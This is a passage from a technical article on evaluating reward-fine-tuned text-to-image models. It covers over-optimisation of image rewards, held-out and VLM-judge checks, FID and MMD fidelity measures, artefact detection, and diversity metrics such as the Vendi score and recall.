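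Each single-reward run improved the score it optimised and, at most, scores of a similar type. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised that reward but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. This is perhaps the most informative result, because all three are meant to reflect general quality or prompt match, and none was a training target.

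Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. Up to that point the HPS curve was still rising and showed no sign of the collapse, but the prompt-match scores had already dropped.

The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains and reduced the conflict between how images look and how well they match the prompt. It didn't eliminate the oversaturation or the misshapen and duplicated objects. Combining rewards also leaves fewer scores for checking a gain, because HPS and the detector are then both optimised.

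The curves for the 7-billion-parameter version look similar. Training on the detector also raised ORM, because both depend on recognising the requested objects. A developer who checked only ORM would have judged the training a success, even though HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA did not improve.

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

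| Reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

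For the smaller model, training on any of the rewards improved all three ratings, even realism. The base model may have been so weak that training helped overall despite the new faults, or GPT-4o may have overlooked those faults. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right. For the larger model, training on HPS improved the aesthetic rating but clearly reduced realism and slightly reduced consistency. The evidence of over-optimisation is therefore strongest in this case, because GPT-4o's ratings are consistent with the curves.

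### When held-out scores disagree

Held-out scores often move in different directions, as they do in Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels alter a classifier's output although a person sees no difference. Methods that backpropagate through the reward may find such changes, especially where the reward is "sharp", meaning that it drops steeply when the image changes slightly. Kim and Sim therefore maximise the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of the image, which they approximate with one step against the gradient:

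$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

They do the same for small changes to the generator's weights.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human preference. Sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). But these measurements were taken during training, when many things change together, so they don't prove that sharpness caused the lower scores.

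In the run that Kim and Sim use as an illustration, HPSv2.1 rises while the other scores and the appearance of the images get worse. Their tables show a milder effect. Fine-tuning with AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 on the HPSv2 test prompts and lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but ImageReward rose from −0.07 to 0.03. Because the two scores that were not optimised moved in opposite directions, the tables alone don't establish that the images got worse.

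Kim and Sim's modified reward raised all three scores, to 32.02, 21.53 and 0.53. This is better than early stopping would give, because only holding training back would have lowered HPSv2.1. However, all three are preference scores, and Kim and Sim describe their study with 17 human raters as too small for firm conclusions. They also report two different ImageReward scores for another method, DRTune, with the modified reward, 1.452 in the main table and 0.903 in the text and a later table.

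Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used this kind of check to compare methods. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, they plotted a held-out score against the optimised score and called the result cross-reward generalisation. A curve that falls, or rises only slowly, indicates over-optimisation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Aesthetic Score and checked it with ImageReward, then trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, and the reverse.

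At equal reward, the methods had different held-out scores. When DDPO updated the model 100 times per round of data instead of twice, it learned faster but generalised worse. At an Aesthetic Score of about 7, AlignProp painted every animal in one style, while DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grass, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". The generator is now old, but the plot is still useful because it separates a method's speed from the damage it does.

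### When scores share their errors

Two of Zhang and colleagues' three comparisons were weaker than they look, because they used HPSv2 and PickScore to check each other. The two networks are much alike because they start from the same CLIP variant. Both are also trained on people's choices between generated images, so they can learn the same preferences.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $q$ be an image's true quality, $s$ an error that both scores share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ errors that belong to only one of them:

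$$\text{optimised score} = q + s + e_1, \qquad \text{held-out score} = q + s + e_2$$

Suppose the four terms are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. Selecting images for a high optimised score then raises $q$, $s$ and $e_1$ equally. For every 3 points the optimised score gains, the held-out score gains 2 and true quality gains 1. The held-out score excludes the false gain from $e_1$, but it still overstates the real improvement by a factor of two because it includes $s$. If a few images have a very large shared error, both scores can rise while quality falls.

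If two scores agree on a gain, the generator has not merely exploited a quirk of the optimised network, but the gain may still come from a bias that both scores share. For example, HPSv2.1, PickScore and HPSv3 all favour attractive faces.

Disagreement between the reward and a held-out score is more informative than agreement, but a fall in the held-out score doesn't prove that the images got worse. CLIPScore can drop because an image has more detail than its prompt mentions. In Zheng and colleagues' PickScore run, GenEval also fell, and extra detail is a less likely explanation for that drop.

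In the same run, CLIPScore fell even though it is built on CLIP, like PickScore, and ImageReward rose even though it is built on BLIP. What each score was meant to measure predicted whether it rose or fell better than its backbone did. This pattern comes from one table and may not generalise, but a different backbone alone clearly doesn't make a check independent.

Developers can measure how often two scores make the same errors if they have pairs of images for which people have chosen the better one. PickScore and HPSv2 each misjudge about a third of Ma and colleagues' test pairs, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12% of the pairs. A much higher percentage, after excluding pairs on which people disagree, would mean that the two scores share errors. Some of the pairs should come from the optimised model, because its images may cause errors that ordinary images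 don't.

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) shows that shared errors can change the outcome of a comparison. For each of 398 prompts, he compared one image from SD3.5-M after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval with the best of 16 images from the base model, chosen by the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B. People judged the trained model's images correct 5.5 percentage points more often, and a second check with new images gave a difference of 6.5 points.

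Two automatic judges gave different results on the images from the first check. One was an object detector, the same kind of model as the training reward. It measured a gap almost twice as large as people did, because it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's. The other was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model like the picker. It accepted more of the picker's mistakes and measured no gap. Both judges were formally held out, since neither was used in training or selection. The picker and Qwen3-VL-8B come from different model families, but both use a Qwen3 language model.

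The best checks therefore differ from the optimised score in architecture, in training data and in the question they answer:

| Optimised score | Weak checks | Stronger checks |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore or HPSv2.1 | Each other, Aesthetic Score | An object detector, question answering about the prompt |
| An object detector | Other detectors, GenEval | A preference score, question answering, DeQA |
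| A vision-language model's answers | Similar models, especially with the same language model | An object detector, a text reader for prompts that ask for writing |

Even the stronger checks can miss the same flaws. When Hong and colleagues tested existing rewards on pairs of images with and without artefacts, several did no better than chance. Bhatnagar advises inspecting the selected images by hand.

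### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models are attractive as held-out scores because they can answer almost any question about an image, but whether their answers match people's depends on the question. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 people to compare pairs of images from 14 open generators, overall and on six attributes, and gave several vision-language models the same task.

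GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, compared with 0.50 for PickScore. This is good only relative to other automatic scores, though Parthasarathy and colleagues describe it as good alignment. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was just 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for PickScore. Exact agreement is hard on a five-point scale, so kappa probably understates how useful the ratings are.

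The overall figure also does not show how differently people and the models form their ratings. People's overall ratings were closely related to most of the attributes but not to whether the requested objects were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were strongly related to whether the objects were present. GPT-4o's ratings for the separate attributes were almost unrelated to one another, whereas people's often rose and fell together.

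Anatomy was the hardest attribute. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered human figures from a 3D body model and gave half of them impossible joint positions. A human evaluator classified 78% correctly, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52%, about the same as guessing. The two models often marked energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a ball, as distorted. The best model the researchers trained for the task reached 58%. A judge like this could rate a set of images highly overall and still miss the distorted limbs that reward training tends to produce.

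The general models in that test date from 2024, so the result needs retesting before it is applied to current ones. More recent judges can do well on narrower questions. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studies how the order of items in a prompt affects their position in the image, checked four judges against 2,400 human labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.72 for InternVL3-8B, 0.62 for Llama 3.2 11B and 0.47 for LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B. Because judges vary this much, it makes sense to label a few hundred of one's own images before choosing one.

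When a judge sees several images at once, their order can affect its choice. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to pick the best of three or four images for 300 prompts about everyday life in different cultures. It chose the first image in 49% of calls, against 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice for 60% of the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human rating of its picks was only 0.039 higher than that of random picks. A majority vote over three orders raised this gain to 0.065.

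Seo also tried trusting Qwen's picks only when a second judge, SmolVLM2, agreed, but SmolVLM2 favoured early positions too. On the 59 prompts where both chose the same image, the picks were worse than random by 0.060, while on the remaining prompts Qwen's picks were better than random by 0.064. The two judges often agreed because of an image's position rather than its content. Requiring Qwen to give the same answer in all three orders worked much better, with a gain of 0.141 on the prompts that passed. For a larger 8B judge with little position bias, however, the same filter mostly discarded good decisions, so a filter has to be chosen for the errors a particular judge makes.

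Asking a judge about specific known faults is more useful than asking it for an overall rating. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* distinguishes faults visible in a single image from those that only a comparison reveals. A judge can spot unrequested garbled text in a single image. Training can also push images towards photorealism even when the prompt asks for a cartoon, and the judge detects that shift more reliably when it also sees the base model's image for the same prompt. The paper uses these questions as extra rewards during training, so the resulting scores are optimised. Its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, also supplies the other checklist rewards, so an independent check on the finished model needs a different judge.

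## Measuring loss of visual fidelity

Generated images can lose fidelity by no longer looking like the images they should resemble, or by containing artefacts. Researchers usually measure the first kind of loss as a distance between a set of generated images and a set of reference images. They have to examine images one at a time to measure artefacts.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common distance between sets is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It relies on Inception, a network that learned to sort photographs into categories. The computation has three steps:

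1. Run every image in both sets through Inception and keep the 2,048 numbers that one of its last layers produces. These are the image's features.
2. For each set, compute the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. Treat each set as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with that mean and covariance, and compute

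$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the centres of the clouds are, and the second measures how much their spread and shape differ. Lower is better, and the value is zero only when the two clouds have the same mean and covariance.

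With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reference images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One tuned model shifts every image by 1 without changing the spread, perhaps because all its pictures are slightly warmer in colour, and its distance is 1.0. Another model keeps the mean, but its standard deviation falls to 0.2, so its images are nearly the same, and its distance is 0.64. A harmless change of style therefore raises the distance more than a severe loss of variety does. Loss of variety alone can raise the distance to at most 1, when all the images are identical, but a shift in the mean can raise it without limit.

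Jena and colleagues illustrate the same problem with three clouds of points and propose a "spectral distance" that compares only the spread. In their experiments, scaling down the weights that fine-tuning added gave competitive FIDs but low recall, which measures how much of the reference set's variety the model still covers. A low FID is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its variety.

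### The choice of reference images

The formula is the same whatever the reference set, but the meaning of the result is not:

| Reference set | What a higher FID means | What can raise it without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | The images look less like photographs | Prompts that ask for drawings, or a more polished style |
| Curated images | The images are further from a chosen standard | Different subjects in the two sets |
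| The base model's images | Tuning has changed the output | Corrections of the base model's faults |

*Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), which trains a generator on PickScore, reports FID against real images alongside preference scores. Real photographs are the natural reference when the generator's task is to reproduce them, as in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The generator in that paper, SiT, produces an image for a category name, such as a breed of dog, and learned from photographs in those categories. Training it on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising increased its FID from 8.30 to 34.26. The images lost variety and showed strange rainbow patterns. This is clear evidence of damage, but FID alone isn't enough to tell how much of the increase came from each problem.

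Work on text-to-image models often compares images with the base model's own output rather than with photographs, which are a poor standard for a prompt such as "a watercolour of a fox". Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's images for the same prompts and seeds. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the distance from the base model "drift" in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. They trained SD3.5-M on GenEval and, separately, on writing legible text in images. At equal reward, their method produced up to 12% less drift than training with a KL penalty.

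Less drift is probably an advantage on those two tasks, because counting objects or spelling words correctly doesn't require a new style. Training on PickScore, however, is meant to change how images look, so some drift is a sign that it worked. Measuring drift from the base model also penalises a tuned model for correcting the base model's faults. If the base model often draws hands with six fingers, a tuned model that draws five moves away from the reference and scores worse.

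Curated images, such as pictures chosen by professional artists, would avoid both problems if they covered the same subjects and styles as the prompts. Papers on reward training rarely seem to use them, perhaps because a suitable set is expensive to collect. The curated and generated images need to show the same subjects, or FID will partly measure the difference between, say, landscapes and portraits.

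### Sample size, features and the Gaussian assumption

FID is too high when the sets are small. Take two sets of $n$ images from the same generator, with different random seeds. The true distance is zero, but the two sample means differ by chance, and the first term of the formula averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

Errors in the covariances add more. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a sample of $n$ images can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. Jena and colleagues used 2,000 images per model, so each sample has no variation in at least 49 directions. Li and colleagues used 50,000 images, which is the common convention.

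FIDs are comparable only when they are computed from image sets of equal size. The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the FID between two sets generated by the base model with different seeds. In Jena and colleagues' comparison, the base model scores exactly 0 because its images are the reference. A fresh set from the same model would score above 0, so a tuned model's FID overstates how far it has moved from the base model.

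Inception's features are a second weakness. The network learned to tell categories of photographs apart, so its features may miss errors that don't change the category, such as a fifth leg on a dog. There is also little reason to expect them to describe paintings or cartoons well. Many researchers therefore apply the same formula to features from DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without category labels.

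Li and colleagues also used FID itself as a reward, which gives some evidence on whether the two versions agree. They kept a set of generated images, replaced 1% of it with new ones, and rewarded the new images according to the FID of the updated set. This lowered SiT's FID by 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77, and its DINOv2 distance by 28%, from 230.39 to 164.88. Because FID was the optimised score, the DINOv2 distance serves as a held-out check, but it doesn't address the Gaussian assumption that both distances make.

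That assumption can hide a large loss. Suppose the single feature from the earlier example took only the values −1 and +1, each half the time. Its mean would be 0 and its standard deviation 1, so its distance from a Gaussian reference with the same mean and standard deviation would be zero, even though the model made only two kinds of image.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the assumption by comparing images in pairs. A function $k$, the kernel, gives the similarity of two images, for example 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. With $x, x'$ drawn from one set and $y, y'$ from the other,

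$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

MMD is large when images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set. Passaro and colleagues note that if the kernel is of a type called characteristic, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. CMMD, a proposed replacement for FID, computes MMD on CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2}$, which is characteristic. The width $h$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

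The table applies this kernel to the one-feature examples. The reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Change | Fréchet distance | MMD², $h=0.5$ | MMD², $h=1$ | MMD², $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves to 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation falls to 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Only the values −1 and +1 remain | 0 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

MMD detects the two-value case, but only barely with the widest kernel. A narrow kernel gives more weight to the loss of variety than to the shift, and a wide kernel does the reverse. MMD thus avoids assuming a shape for the distribution but requires choosing a kernel width, which should be reported with the result.

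CMMD has a further drawback for models trained on PickScore or HPSv2. Both rewards are built on CLIP, and CMMD measures distance on CLIP features, so it may miss the same flaws as the reward. A distance on DINOv2 features is a more independent check. Passaro and colleagues avoid feature networks by computing an MMD on latents, the compressed form in which the generator produces its images.

MMD can also help to find the images responsible for a large distance. For an image $x$ from the tuned model, one computes its average similarity to the tuned images minus its average similarity to the reference images:

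$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{tuned}}[k(x,x')] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{reference}}[k(x,y)]$$

Images with a high $g$ are typical of the tuned model and unusual in the reference set. Passaro and colleagues subtract a similar quantity from each image's reward during training. An evaluator can sort the images by $g$ to see quickly what has changed.

Precision measures fidelity separately from diversity, which none of these distances does. For each reference image, one draws a sphere in feature space that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. A model that returns the same good image every time can have a precision of 100%, which is correct for a measure of fidelity alone. But precision still depends on the reference set. If tuning gives the generated images a new style,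 they may all fall outside the spheres without looking any worse. Poor images can also fall inside a sphere, because an unusual reference image is far from its neighbours and so has a large sphere.

### Distance to a less strongly tuned model

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) uses FID to measure over-optimisation. The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on human preferences with KL penalties of different strengths $\beta$ and treated the model with $\beta = 2{,}000$ as healthy. They describe three models with weaker penalties as mildly, moderately and severely reward-hacked, and measured the FID between each one's images and the healthy model's on 1,000 prompts. Their method then blended each of the three with the base model at every denoising step to imitate a stronger penalty.

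| Penalty $\beta$ | FID to the $\beta=2{,}000$ model | After blending |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The measurement assumes that the reference model is sound and that moving away from it is harmful. Manujith and colleagues justify this by pointing out that over-optimisation shows up as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. But FID measures how far images are from the reference, not in which direction. The untuned SDXL would also be some distance away, and nobody would call it reward-hacked. The table also lacks a baseline FID between two sets of images from the $\beta=2{,}000$ model. If there was one image per prompt, sampling error alone would put that baseline well above zero. The fall from 50.04 to 48.43 may therefore be noise, though the fall from 72.98 to 50.71 is probably real.

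The scores Manujith and colleagues report for the same models raise another doubt. The model with $\beta=500$ scores lower than the healthy one on PickScore (0.2273 against 0.2313), HPSv2 (0.2869 against 0.2921) and CLIP (0.3628 against 0.3752). In reward over-optimisation, however, the optimised score should rise. The training may have raised some other quantity, since methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as Diffusion-DPO, which they give as an example, don't maximise PickScore. Even so, the model got worse by every available measure, and an ordinary preference score would have been enough to detect this without FID.

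### Artefacts in single images

A distance between sets of images can't show whether a particular picture is faulty. The single-image checks that take the least compute use simple pixel statistics. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), which trains generators on ImageReward, tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness, because over-optimisation can push them to extreme values. These statistics can expose garish colour or blank backgrounds within minutes, but they can't detect faults such as a third arm.

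The choice of images to inspect also matters. In *DiT-Air* (2025), fine-tuning on HPSv2 occasionally produced poor images with very high scores, which the developers dealt with by stopping early. Such images hardly affect an average but are easy to find among the top results when sorted by reward. Artefacts may also appear late in training, where an early check would miss them. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a model trained with Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 epochs before the method's characteristic artefacts began to appear.

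No-reference quality scores could automate the inspection. These are networks, such as DeQA and MANIQA, that rate an image's technical quality without comparing it with another image. Hong and colleagues tested both, along with several rewards, on 202 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but human annotators found artefacts in only one. A score was right if it was higher for the clean image, and a tie counted as half. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

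| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% | 73.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% | 78.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% | 78.2% |
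| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80.2% | 80.5% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would be right on between about 43% and 57% of them in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are worse than guessing, so they tend to favour the faulty image. One possible reason is that busier scenes are more attractive but also give the generator more chances to make mistakes. Technical quality scores are also typically trained on blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs, and a sharp picture of a malformed hand has none of those defects.

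Ties explain the results in the middle of the table. Grounding DINO and ORM give both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, because both images contain the requested objects. When the scores differ, the ranking is usually correct. During training, a tie neither rewards nor penalises the artefact.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own score, based on the answer of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to a question about artefacts. They began with a one-line question and had the model answer it for labelled images. An automatic procedure then repeatedly rewrote the question in response to the model's mistakes and kept the best versions. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure used only about 200 labelled examples. If these overlap with the test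 pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

On a related task, vision-language models do much worse without such preparation. In *PortraitGen*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed 1,000 pairs of images, each a real portrait and a generated counterpart, to two versions of Qwen3-VL and asked which image looked more artificial. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 51% of the time and the 235-billion-parameter version 54%. After fine-tuning on 30,000 such pairs, the smaller model reached 96%.

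That result is less useful for detecting visible faults than it looks, because the training labels marked the generated image as the more artificial one in every pair, even if it had no obvious defect. The fine-tuned model may therefore recognise traces of particular generators that no viewer would notice. The researchers trained a second score on human ratings of content, for which artefacts were one reason to give 0 out of 2. FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.63 on this score and SD3.5-M averaged 0.94, but FLUX.1-dev had the higher PickScore, at 22.66 compared with 22.17. Ranking models by a preference score may thus favour the one with more artefacts.

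### When a change counts as a loss

In Hong and colleagues' WISE results, whether training caused a loss of visual fidelity depends on which models are compared. For the smaller Janus-Pro model, training on HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The table gives each rating with and without ArtifactReward for all four original rewards.

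| Original reward | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Training on HPS made the 1B model's images more realistic than its base model's, but their realism was still 0.12 below what the same training could have achieved. This shortfall shows room for improvement, but only the comparison with the base model can show whether training did harm. For the 7B model, both comparisons count against training on HPS alone, which lowered realism below the base model's 0.55, while adding ArtifactReward raised it well above that level.

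These are a model's judgements, and different automatic measures of realism can give different results. When the 1B model was trained on HPS, GPT-4o rated its images as more realistic, but their ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully. Adding ArtifactReward to the training still seems to help on more than one measure. On a second benchmark with other model judges, the 1B model's rating for perceived quality was 0.406 before training, 0.424 after training on HPS and 0.446 with ArtifactReward added.

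The drop in aesthetic ratings is harder to interpret. It was clear only where HPS was part of the reward, and Hong and colleagues attribute it to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the earlier ratings were partly a result of oversaturation, and losing it is an improvement for anyone who wants images that look like photographs, though a poster designer might prefer the stronger colour.

The weights in an overall score determine the outcome of such disagreements, often without the reader noticing. WISE gives 70% of the weight to consistency with the prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to aesthetics. Training the 7B model on HPS lowered this score slightly, from 0.469 to 0.451. If the weights for realism and aesthetics are swapped, the same ratings give 0.469 both before and after training.

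## Measuring loss of diversity

A generator can lose variety within one prompt, when different seeds give nearly the same picture, or across prompts, when pictures of different subjects share one palette, lighting or layout. Either loss can occur alone. One model might produce the same picture every time for a given subject, while another might generate every subject in many poses but always against the same pale background.

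A single figure for images from many prompts mixes the two. If a network turns each image into a point $x$ in feature space, the variance of all the points is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

If differences between prompts account for three quarters of a model's measured variety, the model could return the same image for every seed of a given prompt and lose only a quarter of that variety.

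### Prompts, seeds and sample size

The base model and the optimised model should run on the same prompts and seeds, as with held-out scores. Variety within prompts is the average of the measure computed separately for each prompt. Variety across prompts can be measured by taking one image per prompt, all from the same seed, computing the distances between these images, and repeating this for other seeds. If the optimised model's distances are smaller than the base model's, its images have become more alike even though they show the same subjects as before.

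Studies differ in how many images they generate per prompt. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) used 8 images for each of 200 prompts, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 40 for each of 40 prompts.

Eight images per prompt are enough to estimate the average distance between images if there are many prompts, but they often miss rare compositions. A composition that the base model produces 5% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in 8 images and an 87% chance in 40. Prompts also vary widely in how much they leave open, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling prompts rather than individual image pairs.

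### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest measure is the average distance between all pairs of the $n$ images for a prompt:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The result depends on the network behind $d$. LPIPS compares two images position by position, using the activations of a network trained to classify photographs, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It is very sensitive to texture and position, so moving the same dog to the other side of the picture can count as a large difference. DreamSim combines features from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) and DINO (an earlier version of DINOv2), and is tuned on human judgements of similarity. It responds more to content and layout. DINOv2 features aren't tuned on human judgements but, unlike DreamSim's, don't draw on CLIP.

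Diversity values from different papers are rarely comparable. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* averages squared Euclidean distances, while Zhang and Liu average cosine distances, which equal 1 minus the cosine similarity. For features of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so even the same network and images would give different values.

An average distance also can't show how the images are grouped. Suppose eight images form two groups of four, with identical images inside each group and a distance of 1 between the groups. Of the 28 pairs, 16 have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.57. Eight images that are all 0.57 apart have the same average, though a user would see eight different pictures instead of two.

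### The Vendi score

The Vendi score separates these cases because it estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between all pairs of images, with 1 on the diagonal because every image is identical to itself. Dividing $K$ by the number of images gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $p_1, \dots, p_n$ add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction, and the score is

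$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all the images are the same, one direction holds everything and the score is 1. The more evenly the shares are spread, the higher the score. The table shows four cases with four images each:

| Four images | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
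| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

In the third case, the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ and the other three are 0.5. Dividing by 4 gives the values in the table. The sum in the exponent is then about 1.07, and its exponential is about 2.93.

The Vendi score is 2 for the two groups of four identical images, where the similarity between groups is 0. It is 5.3 for the eight evenly spaced images, where every pair has a similarity of 0.43.

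The score can't exceed the number of images, so it is only comparable between sets of equal size. It also depends on the similarity function. Many networks give even unrelated images a similarity well above 0, which keeps the score far below its maximum.

A diversity score also depends on whether the set of images covers one prompt or many. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports a Vendi score of 78.96 for the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The maximum for the 40 images of one prompt is 40, so the score must cover images from several prompts. When the test grew from 40 prompts to 100, the same model's score rose to 94.11, while its average DreamSim distance within prompts barely changed (0.748 and 0.751). A pooled score can stay high even after diversity within each prompt collapses. If a model produced 40 copies of a single image for each of 40 prompts, and the images for different prompts were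 unrelated, the pooled score would be 40, while the score within each prompt would be 1.

### Recall and the spectral distance

Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around the optimised model's images, the reverse of the construction used for precision. Both Jena and colleagues and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* extend each sphere to the tenth nearest neighbour.

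Recall falls when the optimised model stops making some kinds of image, but also when it makes them all in a new style. It can therefore fall while other measures of diversity rise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS, which adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation, raised the DreamSim distance from 0.748 to 0.781 and the pooled Vendi score from 79.0 to 83.2, but lowered recall from 1 to 0.66. The images were more varied but covered less of the base model's range. The starting recall of 1 is inflated because it comes from comparing a set of images with itself, as does the base model's FID of 0.

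Jena and colleagues designed their spectral distance to ignore a change of style. One computes the covariance matrix of the Inception features for each set of images and takes its eigenvalues, which are the variances along that set's own main directions. One then sorts them by size and compares them in order:

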